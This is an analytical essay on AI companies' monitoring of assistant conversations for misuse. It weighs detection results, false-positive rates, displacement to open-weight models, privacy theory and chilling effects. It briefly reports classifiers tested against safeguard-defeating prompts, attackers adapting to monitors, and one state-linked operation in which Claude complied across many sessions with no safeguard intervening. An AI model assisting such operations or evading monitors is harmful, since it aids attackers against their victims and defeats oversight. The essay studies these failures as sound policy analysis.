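The number of banned accounts overstates what monitoring alone achieves, because the evidence behind a ban can also come from elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources as ways the company finds misuse, alongside its detection tools and enforcement staff. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through both automated safeguards and investigations, so the total doesn't show how many the software would have found by itself.

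OpenAI's largest published case also came to light after the operation had achieved some success. In October 2026 the company announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. The campaign ran a fake think-tank whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI gave the campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale, because there was evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports, and the operators had also asked its models to find incidents they could claim credit for. A company that reads conversations learns what users claim to have done, and some users exaggerate.

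The companies catch some operations early. Anthropic closed an account behind about 70 fake news websites before they had built a real audience. Propagandists plan and write with the assistant before they publish, so the company can detect an operation while it is being prepared. Network attacks leave much less time. In one of the 2026 cases, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Weapons projects are slower, but a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned the group. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

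Anthropic introduced compulsory storage for its Fable and Mythos models, but the only misuse of them in its 2026 report was one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. The report therefore contains no attack, fraud or weapons project that the company discovered because of the rule. One possible reason is that the rule was less than three months old when the reporting period ended. The extra safeguards on those models may also have kept attackers away, or attackers may have found older models good enough. Anthropic may instead have missed some misuse, and the published evidence can't show which of these explanations are correct.

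### Why most flags would be false

The company believes that the published cases are all true positives. Judging a monitoring system also requires knowing how many harmless people it flags, which depends heavily on how rare dangerous users are.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious harm. The base rate, or share of accounts that are dangerous, is 1 in 100,000. A classifier flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, confirm 80% of the true flags and clear 95% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative assumptions.

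| Stage | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 72 | about 500 | 12.6% |

The classifier flags about 10,090 accounts, and more than 99% of them are harmless. About seven in eight of the accounts still flagged after review are harmless too, and their owners may lose access or face worse. Of the 100 dangerous users, 28 are not caught, because the classifier misses 10 and the reviewers clear another 18.

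This result follows from the size of the harmless group. The classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless accounts, but 0.1% of ten million is 10,000. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is dangerous by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001), and a reviewer's agreement multiplies them by another 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05), so starting odds of about 1 to 100,000 rise to about 1 to 7. For half of the flagged accounts to be dangerous before any review, the classifier would have to flag only about 9 harmless accounts in a million, instead of the 1,000 the example assumes.

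The problem is worse if the error rate applies to each conversation. A harmless person who has 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.999^1000) if the errors were independent. In practice they are not independent, and they would fall mainly on people whose lawful work resembles misuse. A security consultant or a virologist might be flagged every week, while someone who asks for recipes might never be flagged.

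Flags are also more accurate for common kinds of misuse than for rare ones. If 1 account in 1,000 belonged to a fraudster, about 47% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. So a company can expect its flags to be least reliable for the rare, catastrophic kinds of misuse that best justify monitoring everyone.

Defenders of monitoring can fairly answer that a search can be useful without being precise. The classifier in the example narrows ten million accounts to about ten thousand. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year's work. How strong the evidence must be depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only passes a request to a weaker model, a false flag does the user little harm. A ban or a report to the police needs much stronger evidence than a flag and a quick reading.

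A real search by Anthropic produced a similar mixture. Anthropic looked through 30 days of use that it linked to institutions of states it regards as adversaries. It counted about 35 separate projects, and the majority were normal scientific work with no military purpose. It had chosen this group because it expected to find more danger there than among users in general.

### Which error rates the companies publish

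The best published figures concern classifiers that block requests in real time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of such a system on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of these prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of real traffic, they raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05% of real traffic.

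Because nearly all traffic is harmless, that last figure is close to a false-positive rate, and half the rate assumed in the example. But it applies to traffic, not accounts. A service that handled 100 million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 50,000 of them. The figure for successful attacks is limited because it comes from prompts that researchers generated in advance, while real attackers can study a system and adapt to it.

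Anthropic also accepts many more false alarms on its strongest models. Its classifiers reroute up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions to another model. Unless misuse is far more common than either company has suggested, almost all of those sessions are harmless.

These numbers describe blocking, not how well flagging and reviewing accounts works. To show that, the companies would have to publish the share of flagged accounts that reviewers find to be breaking the rules, and how often the reviewers are wrong. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes the company's detection tools, human review and appeals by email, but gives no error rates for them. The number of successful appeals would give only a minimum count of mistakes, since some people who lose an account unfairly move to another company instead of appealing.

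The share of dangerous accounts that nobody flags is the hardest number to obtain. The 2026 threat report shows that it is above zero, because in one operation linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. A company could estimate the share by having trusted testers stage harmless imitations of misuse on ordinary accounts, without warning the reviewers, and counting how many the reviewers find. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

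Better software would not remove all the errors, because the text of a conversation often does not show what the user intends. Two of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved researchers redesigning toxins, which could lead to medicines or to weapons. The classifiers let most of this work through by design. Anthropic concluded that in such fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and the company wants to combine classifiers with stored data and checks on who the user is. Its conclusion weakens the case for relying on the content of conversations at all in the areas that worry the company most. A reviewer may learn more from knowing that a request comes from a licensed laboratory than from reading another month of messages.

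### Displacement to unmonitored models

Even a company that found every dangerous account could not stop its users from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unmonitored. The threat reports contain several examples. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI described a Chinese operation that used the models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the users later had it improve status reports about the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concludes more generally that such groups may use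 different AI models at different stages of their work.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. If these averages held for Fable 5, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and January 2027. The lag for a particular model may differ from the average, and a model that matches another on tests may still be less useful in practice. But the estimates suggest that monitoring a model restricts access to its abilities for months rather than years.

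Defenders reply that delay and cost still matter. A delay of a few months gives software makers time to use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good one. Because companies keep releasing stronger models, monitoring can continue to cover the most capable ones even as older ones become freely available. Large open-weight models also require expensive hardware and some skill to run. Users who rent the hardware or pay for a hosted version must again go through a company, which may do some monitoring of its own.

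Some evidence supports this reply. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher spent weeks using two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The virology platform's operator made some effort to regain access to Claude after the ban, which suggests that the alternatives were worse or less convenient. However, the bird flu case supports blocking requests, which a company can do without storing anything.

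Delay and cost may stop a novice acting on impulse, or at least slow one down. A state intelligence service can buy hardware and hire engineers, so it loses little when a company closes its accounts. Monitoring may therefore still be worth a good deal in biology, where much of the concern is about novices, even if some misuse moves elsewhere. It is worth less against state espionage, the field of Anthropic's best-known success.

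Monitoring might also affect the length of the lag. Anthropic reports that seven Chinese laboratories, some of which release open-weight models, have distilled its models since February 2026. It says the largest campaign, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. If copying Claude helps these laboratories catch up, detecting it gives other monitoring more time to be useful. But Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product, and when it closed one large group of accounts, the operators quickly shifted their traffic to a second.

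### The precedent of telephone records

Outsiders with access to the files have assessed at least one large monitoring programme. For years the US National Security Agency collected call records in bulk from American telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. Analysts could search them starting from a number they had reason to connect with terrorism. After the programme became public in 2013, officials defended it with a list of successes, twelve of which involved the telephone records.

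The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme and reported in January 2014 that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. He had sent money to a Somali armed group but was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without them. A majority recommended ending the programme. Two of the five members disagreed, partly because they thought counting foiled plots was too narrow a test. Records can also show that a suspect has no contacts in the country, which lets investigators look elsewhere.

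The board found more value in a different programme, which intercepted the communications of selected foreigners abroad. Its review later in 2014 found that this programme had led investigators to previously unknown suspects or plots in about thirty cases. The telephone programme added little because investigators could usually get the same information by asking for the records of a particular suspect.

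AI companies can already claim more for their monitoring than officials could for the telephone programme. Anthropic says it discovered GTG-1002 itself, from activity on its own service that no other investigator could see. If its account is accurate, the case would pass the board's test. But the case would not settle whether businesses should have to give up their no-storage agreements, because that depends on what stored conversations add to real-time classifiers and targeted investigation of suspicious accounts. The board answered the equivalent question about the telephone programme by reading the case files behind the officials' twelve successes. No outside body appears to have published a comparable check of the cases in Anthropic's or OpenAI's threat reports.

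## Is privacy lost when only software reads a conversation?

Anthropic and OpenAI play down the harm of monitoring by stressing that software does nearly all of it. The article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it", because software has to decrypt text to scan it. Users should therefore be reassured only if having software read their conversations does them no harm, or much less than having a person read them.

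### Posner's claim

Supporters of American intelligence agencies made the same defence twenty years earlier. In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to listen in on some communications without court orders. The federal judge Richard Posner then argued in the *Washington Post* that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that computers first search the material for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value, so officers never read most of it. The blog TeachPrivacy reproduced and criticised the passage.

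Posner's last point is true if the alternative is for people to read every account. In the previous section's worked example, a classifier narrows ten million accounts to about 10,000 for human review. But no company could pay people to read all ten million. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, recalls that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, steamed open letters by hand and never managed to check all the outgoing mail. The cost of labour used to protect most people from surveillance, and software removes that protection. Compared with no monitoring, the classifier exposes about 10,000 people to a human reader.

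The Manhattan Institute's *Computers Can't Eavesdrop* defended the claim that software can't invade privacy because it isn't sentient. It mocked people who felt violated by the NSA's machines for believing that their individuality could interest a silicon chip, though it conceded that the programme had probably broken the law. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, agreed that computers aren't sentient but saw the programme as officials watching everyone because they could. The security writer Bruce Schneier also rejected the defence, noting in *The Problem With Computer Surveillance* that the US Defense Department counts data as "collected" only once a person looks at or analyses them. Under that definition, an agency can store millions of messages and truthfully say that it hasn't collected them.

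Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what privacy is.

### Four accounts of privacy

On the access account, you lose privacy only when someone actually obtains your information. Macnish (2016), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends this view with the example of a man who forgets his diary in a café and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If she has kept it shut, he has lost control of the diary but none of his privacy. In another version, she still hasn't opened it but claims she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. He still has his privacy, but he is worse off than if she had read the diary out of curiosity and done nothing more.

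Macnish concludes that taking control of someone's information can do serious harm without reducing their privacy. Part of the harm is risk, which he explains using the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's scheme, which sorts risky choices by who decides, who could gain and who could be harmed. The man fills all three roles while he has his diary, but once the stranger has it, she decides and could gain, while he could be harmed. A company that stores conversations is in much the same position as the stranger, except that safety monitoring, when it works, also benefits possible victims who neither decide nor risk being harmed by the decision.

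The more popular view is that privacy is control over one's personal information. Julie Inness, whom Macnish regards as its most thorough defender, imagines a woman who hides under her bed from a peeping Tom. He doesn't see her, but Inness thinks he has done more than threaten her privacy. Macnish replies that the man invaded a private space by looking into the bedroom, but would have taken information only if he had seen her.

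Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, distinguishes two kinds of control. You have "leeway control" if you can decide whether or not someone learns a fact about you, and "source control" if, roughly, what others learn about you comes from your own choice. Suppose the stranger in the café is strong and determined to read the diary whatever its owner wants. The owner then lacks leeway control. But if he asks her to read the last page before she opens the diary, he still has source control, because the disclosure comes from his own choice. Menges argues that privacy requires only source control, so you lose no privacy when someone could easily read your information but hasn't. His version of the control account therefore agrees with Macnish about stored data that nobody has opened.

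Contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, makes neither secrecy nor control the test. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, meaning a flow that follows the legitimate norms of its social setting. A full description of a flow has five parts:

- the person the information is about
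- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with a warrant", which she calls the transmission principle

Many patients wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object to the doctor selling them to a marketing company, an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*. When a new practice breaks established norms, Nissenbaum favours the norms by default. The practice can still be justified, depending on the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For instance, patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of seeing one.

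The republican account, named after a tradition in political philosophy, starts from an idea of freedom. Horder (2021), in *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty*, explains that for Philip Pettit, a person is not truly free if being left alone depends on other people choosing not to interfere. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could change his mind. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, argues that a loss of privacy can put people under this kind of power. This explains what is wrong with a loss that the person never discovers and nobody acts on. The account is mainly a theory of why privacy matters, so it can be combined with any of the other definitions. Republicans came to value privacy late. According to *Privacy in the republic* (2019), they traditionally worried that people would use a right to privacy to evade their civic duties.

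### Four ways to handle a conversation

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant which poisonings doctors most often miss. The company might handle her conversation in one of four ways. It could have a classifier score the conversation, then delete both the text and the score. It could store the text for 30 days without anyone opening it. It could store the text and let a reviewer open it only if software flags it. Or it could have a language model read her stored conversations, summarise them and judge whether she is dangerous. The table applies the definitions above to these cases, which the philosophers did not discuss.

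| Account | Classifier that discards everything | 30-day store nobody opens | Store opened only on a flag | Model that summarises and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No loss | No loss, but a risk of one | Loss for people whose text a reviewer reads | Depends on whether the model understands |
| Control (leeway) | Little or no loss | Loss for everyone | Loss for everyone, greater for those whose text a reviewer reads | Loss for everyone |
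| Control (source) | No loss | No loss | Loss for people whose text a reviewer reads, unless they chose this | Depends on whether the model counts as another party |
| Contextual integrity | Usually appropriate | Breach if the terms promised deletion | Breach unless legitimate norms allow a reviewer | Probable breach, because the judgement is new information |
| Republican | Slight exposure to the company's power | Exposure for everyone, unless something checks the company | The same, plus the reviewer's power | Greatest exposure, if the company can act on the judgement unchecked |

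The accounts come closest to agreeing about the classifier that discards everything, because nobody learns what the pharmacist asked and no record remains that anyone could misuse. Müller compares such cases to the phone company's computer, which nobody worries about even though it processes the length of every call to print a bill, but he adds that permission to prepare a bill does not cover other kinds of analysis. Nissenbaum is increasingly inclined to add the use of information to her five parameters. That could matter here because the pharmacist sends the same text to the same company as before, but the company now uses it to assess her as well as to answer her. Real systems also tend to keep more than this classifier does. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps classifier results, which are a small record about the user.

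The two accounts differ most over stored text that nobody has opened. On the traditional control account, everyone whose text is stored has lost privacy, whereas on Macnish's account nobody has, because the store is like the closed diary. Macnish is more convincing about what the word "privacy" means. If the company deletes the text unread, nobody has learned anything about the pharmacist, and it would be odd to say she has less privacy than before.

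This only partly helps the companies' case, because the stored conversations still put her at risk. In 2025, during the *New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers, because it had never held their data. A company can honestly promise to delete everything after 30 days and then be barred from doing so. Some organisations refuse to take such risks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose its private questions. The questions contain no personal secrets, so the foundation's objection was about control over valuable information, which a promise that nobody would look did not address.

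Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on the customer. Businesses with zero-retention agreements sent their text on the understanding that Anthropic would not keep it, and the June 2026 rule changed that transmission principle. Nissenbaum's presumption therefore favours those businesses, though the safety benefits of storage could outweigh it. Consumers are harder to place, because they use the same chat window for medical worries, legal problems and recipes, each of which has its own norms elsewhere. For new practices without a clear precedent, Nissenbaum allows one to describe the flow and judge it directly by the interests, values and purposes at stake. A company's terms of service alone can't settle the matter, because she requires norms to be legitimate as well as established.

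The republican objection to storing conversations applies even if the company never opens them. The pharmacist depends on the company's restraint even if it does no monitoring, because a company that stores nothing today could start tomorrow. But storage gives the company power over past conversations too. If its policy or owner changes, it can't go back to conversations it has discarded. The access controls that Anthropic describes restrict individual employees more than they restrict the company, which writes the rules. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that neither company has disclosed its specific criteria for treating something as "unsafe".

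Once a reviewer opens a flagged conversation, even Posner would have to accept that privacy is at stake. The remaining question is whether the flag justified opening it. Müller argues that a suspicion produced by data mining (searching large stores for patterns) is not sufficient legal grounds for breaching a person's privacy. He is writing about state surveillance and court orders, and a company needs no court order to read its own logs. But the evidence is weak in both cases, because most flags for rare dangers are false. A flag may justify a short look at the pharmacist's flagged exchange, but it hardly justifies searching everything else she has written.

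### Is a language model "only software"?

Posner was writing about programs that search for names and phone numbers. A language model could go through the pharmacist's whole history and report that she keeps asking about poisons and recently mentioned a quarrel with her husband. It could then rate her as dangerous and trigger a ban before any employee knew she existed.

Müller's main argument against Posner is a dilemma. If a machine understands what it analyses, it breaches privacy just as a person would. If it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. The second claim was reasonable when Müller wrote, because even supporters of data mining thought it should not trigger enforcement automatically. But the dilemma doesn't cover software that can ban people by itself, since it may understand nothing and still need nobody to complete its analysis. Müller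 also concludes too much from the second claim. A person completes the analysis only for flagged users, so the claim shows a breach of their privacy, not everyone's.

There is a good case that the model is still only software. Macnish assumed a human reader in his 2016 article and left automated searches as an open question. In *Mass Surveillance* (2020), he argues that privacy is lost only when information reaches someone who can understand its meaning, so automated systems without understanding can't reduce privacy by themselves. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment supports applying this to language models. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers that seem fluent to readers outside the room. If Searle is right, a model could write an accurate summary of the pharmacist's worries without anything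 having understood them.

Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, help explain why understanding might matter so much. They think privacy in the strict sense protects our interest in how others perceive us, which we influence by choosing what to reveal to whom. The pharmacist may mind a colleague knowing about her quarrel even if the colleague never mentions it. If a model forms no impression of her, she has lost no privacy in this sense. Elliott and Soifer also argue that most complaints about AI and privacy are really about security, meaning protection from what others might do with the information. A ban is a security harm in this sense, because the pharmacist is harmed by losing her account.

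The opposite answer is that software can intrude on privacy, because a language model can now do what human readers do with what they learn. It can pick people out, draw conclusions about them and treat them differently. Suppose two companies ban the pharmacist after the same analysis of the same messages, one using an employee and the other a model. It is hard to believe that only the first company intruded on her privacy. If that were so, a company could improve its users' privacy by letting the model decide every case. Macnish could accept this result, because he considers automated mass surveillance deeply problematic for reasons other than privacy. But a company that relies on his definition then has to answer those other objections, which apply even when only software reads the messages.

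Anyone who gives this second answer has to explain why the pharmacist can use the assistant without losing privacy, since the assistant is also a language model that reads her messages. The best explanation is that she chose that reader. In Menges's terms, she is the source of what she tells the assistant but not of a second model's report on her. Nissenbaum's metaphor of a "data food chain" adds that information higher up the chain is inferred from information lower down and may not be covered by the same norms. A judgement that someone may be a poisoner is a different type of information from the question about poisons that prompted it.

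We may not know for a long time whether machines understand what they read, and a company's duties to its users shouldn't have to wait for the answer. It seems better to treat the company as the reader. Companies learn about people through their systems as well as their staff, and if a model's judgement changes how the company treats the pharmacist, the company has used information about her. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, took a similar position on the NSA, arguing that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important issue. On this view, users lose very little privacy to a classifier that discards everything, and a good deal to a model that writes a profile of each user. A system that sends the company only a label, such as "possible cyberattack", falls somewhere in between.

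This approach stretches the access account further than Macnish would, and a critic could say that a company can't know what none of its employees knows. Full automation also hides from the pharmacist how she is being judged. Elliott and Soifer observe that people normally see how others react to them and can adjust how they present themselves, but she may learn of the software's judgement only when she loses her account. If she appeals to a person, that person will probably have to read the conversation, so correcting a mistake would mean giving up the privacy that automation had preserved.

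## What does monitoring cost people who have done nothing wrong?

A pharmacist who wants to ask an assistant about poisonings can avoid suspicion by not asking, but she would then know less about something her patients may need her to recognise. Researchers call this a chilling effect: people avoid lawful speech or inquiry because someone may be watching. It is the hardest harm of monitoring to measure, because there is no record of the questions people decided not to ask. People who do ask run other risks. A court, a thief or an employee may obtain what they wrote, or the company may mistake them for someone dangerous.

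### Intellectual privacy

The American law professor Neil Richards uses the term "intellectual privacy" for the freedom to read, think and communicate in private. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) cites his argument that democratic self-government depends on it. People usually try out an idea before they are ready to defend it, and someone who expects an audience tends to keep to safe ideas. On this view, surveillance does harm even if the watcher never punishes anyone, because it changes what people are willing to explore.

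Assistants probably matter more to intellectual privacy than search engines do. A person who types "divorce lawyer" into a search engine reveals an interest, but may tell an assistant about the quarrels, the money and the children. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, describes research in which people were more willing to tell a computer than a person about drugs, crime, unsafe sex and suicidal thoughts, because the machine seemed anonymous and less likely to judge them.

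DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that 32% of American AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and drew its respondents from an online panel, so the figure is rough. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, confirmed that people overshare when a chatbot interviews them on a sensitive topic. Participants who edited their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help disclosed less identifying information. This suggests that some people tell a chatbot more than they would choose to on reflection.

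### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers published leaks from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealing that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies under a programme called PRISM. Penney used the news as a natural experiment. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and Hamas.

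His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before the news and another to the months after:

views in month *t* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D* + β₃*s*

Here *D* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 afterwards, and *s* counts the months since then. The coefficient β₂ measures the immediate jump or fall, and β₃ measures any change in the trend. Across all 48 articles, the immediate fall was over 30%. Penney then removed the Hamas article, because fighting in Gaza had sharply increased its readership in two of the months, and the fall shrank to just under 25%. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the news, but fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

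| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without Hamas) | −24% |
| 30 of the most sensitive of these | −26%; −25% after a statistical correction |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | −19%; −7% after the correction |
| 34 on infrastructure | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views that month, so the news about surveillance can account for only about ten percentage points of the fall. The articles on domestic security are also a problem for Penney's argument. They cover subjects such as the coast guard, which should have worried nobody, yet their views fell by 19%. Penney calls that fall statistically insignificant, but his results give a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. When he corrects for the tendency of one month's views to resemble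 the previous month's, that fall shrinks and loses significance, while the fall for terrorism articles barely changes. There is decent evidence of an extra drop in views of the terrorism articles, but its size is uncertain.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only views on desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This weakens the long decline as evidence, particularly because he compared it with a total for all platforms. People may also have read more than usual about terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing in April, so part of the June fall could be a return to normal. Penney acknowledges that his data can't show whether people found the same information elsewhere.

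Alex Marthews, of the non-profit Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT, studied Google searches around the same date. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes 282 search terms in eleven countries, each independently rated for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney cites a fall of 5%, though another draft of the paper gives roughly 10%. Priceonomics reports that users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", but Americans did not.

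Even a small fall is surprising, because most people may not have cared about the news, as Tucker conceded in a note that Wittes (2014) published on Lawfare. But the data come from Google, which doesn't fully explain how it produces them. IZA World of Labor lists this among several weaknesses. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* also describes a dip in Google searches that ended after a few months. In a survey of Muslim Americans, who had more reason than most to expect surveillance, 77.2% knew no other Muslim who had changed their online behaviour to avoid it. But Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* suggests that some respondents may not have wanted to admit such things over the telephone.

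These studies concern a government that can put people in prison, while an AI company can usually do no worse than close an account. That would make the effect on assistant users smaller. But a conversation reveals more than a page view, and many of the articles Penney studied cover the same weapons and explosives that safety classifiers screen for.

### Experiments with software as the watcher

With a randomised experiment, researchers don't have to guess what else happened in June 2013. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news items over six weeks in autumn 2023. For each item, they randomly selected which participants received a version about data collection. One day, for example, some participants read about a new abortion ban in American states, while others read about women deleting period-tracking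 apps for fear that someone would use the data against them. Participants then reported how comfortable they felt searching, sharing an opinion or disclosing personal information on the topic.

After reading about data collection, people rated their comfort with sharing opinions 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching and 23% for disclosing information. Because the researchers compared each person with themselves at other times, the design supports a causal claim. But the effects are small. They may also pass quickly, since people who happened to receive more items about data collection were not consistently less comfortable overall. The experiment measured comfort more than behavior. Some of the items described a specific danger, such as prosecution for an abortion, and people may have reacted to that danger more than to the data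 collection.

Festic and colleagues think the true effect is larger, because participants trusted the university and already lived with constant data collection. Their data give this some support. Participants scored 3.69 out of 5 on a scale of feeling watched even when the items didn't mention data collection, and only 3.77 when they did.

In workplace experiments for *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that people who knew an AI would assess their work produced more, but at lower quality for a given quantity. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes his own study, in which some people who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language. He expects chatbot users to react similarly, but his article is an opinion piece and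 he reports no test of this.

Researchers disagree about whether people mind being monitored by software more than by a person. Five experiments in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) found that people accepted tracking at work more readily when only technology did it, because it felt less judgemental. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites later work in which people viewed electronic surveillance more negatively than human surveillance. Both findings could be right if people tolerate software that records what they do but resent software that evaluates it. Safety classifiers evaluate what users write, so users may not accept them as readily as Raveendhran and Fast's result suggests.

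None of these experiments involved telling assistant users that the company was checking their questions for misuse, and no such study appears to be public. Anthropic or OpenAI could run one cheaply by showing different notices to randomly chosen users and comparing how often each group asks about sensitive but lawful topics. Until someone does, it is reasonable to guess that the effect is small and mostly temporary.

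If monitoring deterred just 1% of ten million users from asking one lawful question each, 100,000 people would lose something. That is about 200 times the roughly 500 harmless users who were still under suspicion after review in the earlier worked example, though each deterred user would usually lose much less than a user under suspicion.

### What has happened to stored conversations

In the copyright suit that had stopped OpenAI from deleting chats, the *New York Times* also asked for copies. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million. OpenAI was to draw these at random from December 2022 to November 2024, so people's chats could be included without even a false flag. OpenAI said it would remove identifying details, and only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their consultants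 would be able to read the chats. It had offered to search the sample for relevant conversations instead, but the newspaper refused. As a party to the case, OpenAI had a strong reason to stress the intrusion. Still, a federal judge upheld the order to hand over the sample in January 2026, so the harm was no longer hypothetical.

However, OpenAI had those chats because ChatGPT saves users' histories, and it would have had most of them without safety monitoring. Storing chats for 30 days for safety monitoring adds little to the exposure of consumers whose chats the company already keeps for years. It adds much more for businesses whose chats would otherwise not be stored. OpenAI said the demand did not affect its business customers.

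Prosecutors also use chats as evidence. An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases*, reports that this is increasingly common, but the text is AI-generated and names no case. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and cited things he had typed into ChatGPT. Investigators can often find such chats on a suspect's own phone or computer, so their use in court doesn't prove that the company's storage made a difference. Innocent people still have reason to worry, because if one of the pharmacist's patients died of poisoning, her question about which poisonings doctors miss would look incriminating.

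Published figures show few direct government requests for user data. OpenAI reported fewer than 100 in the second half of 2024, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The number has probably grown as investigators have learned what chats contain. OpenAI's count also excludes civil suits, and the order in the copyright case may cover more conversations than years of police requests.

Breaches have exposed chats at smaller or less careful companies. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. In 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot left over 340,000 records in an unprotected cloud store. There appears to be no public report of anyone stealing safety logs from Anthropic or OpenAI, but those logs are an obvious target because they contain users' secrets.

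Chatbots can expose users' conversations in ordinary operation. The Decision Lab's *Chatbot Privacy* summarises a 2026 study in which three chatbots sent readable fragments of conversations to an outside service that records how people use a website. According to the summary, the leaks stopped in private mode on the services that had one. Although staff checked the summary, it was generated by AI, so its details should be treated with caution.

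The companies' terms partly allow function creep, which is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was gathered for. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a comparison of how far the policies for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek let providers reuse chats for training and have people review them. The policies don't show how often providers do either. There is better evidence that safety monitoring is useful for business, because Anthropic also uses it against competitors who copy Claude.

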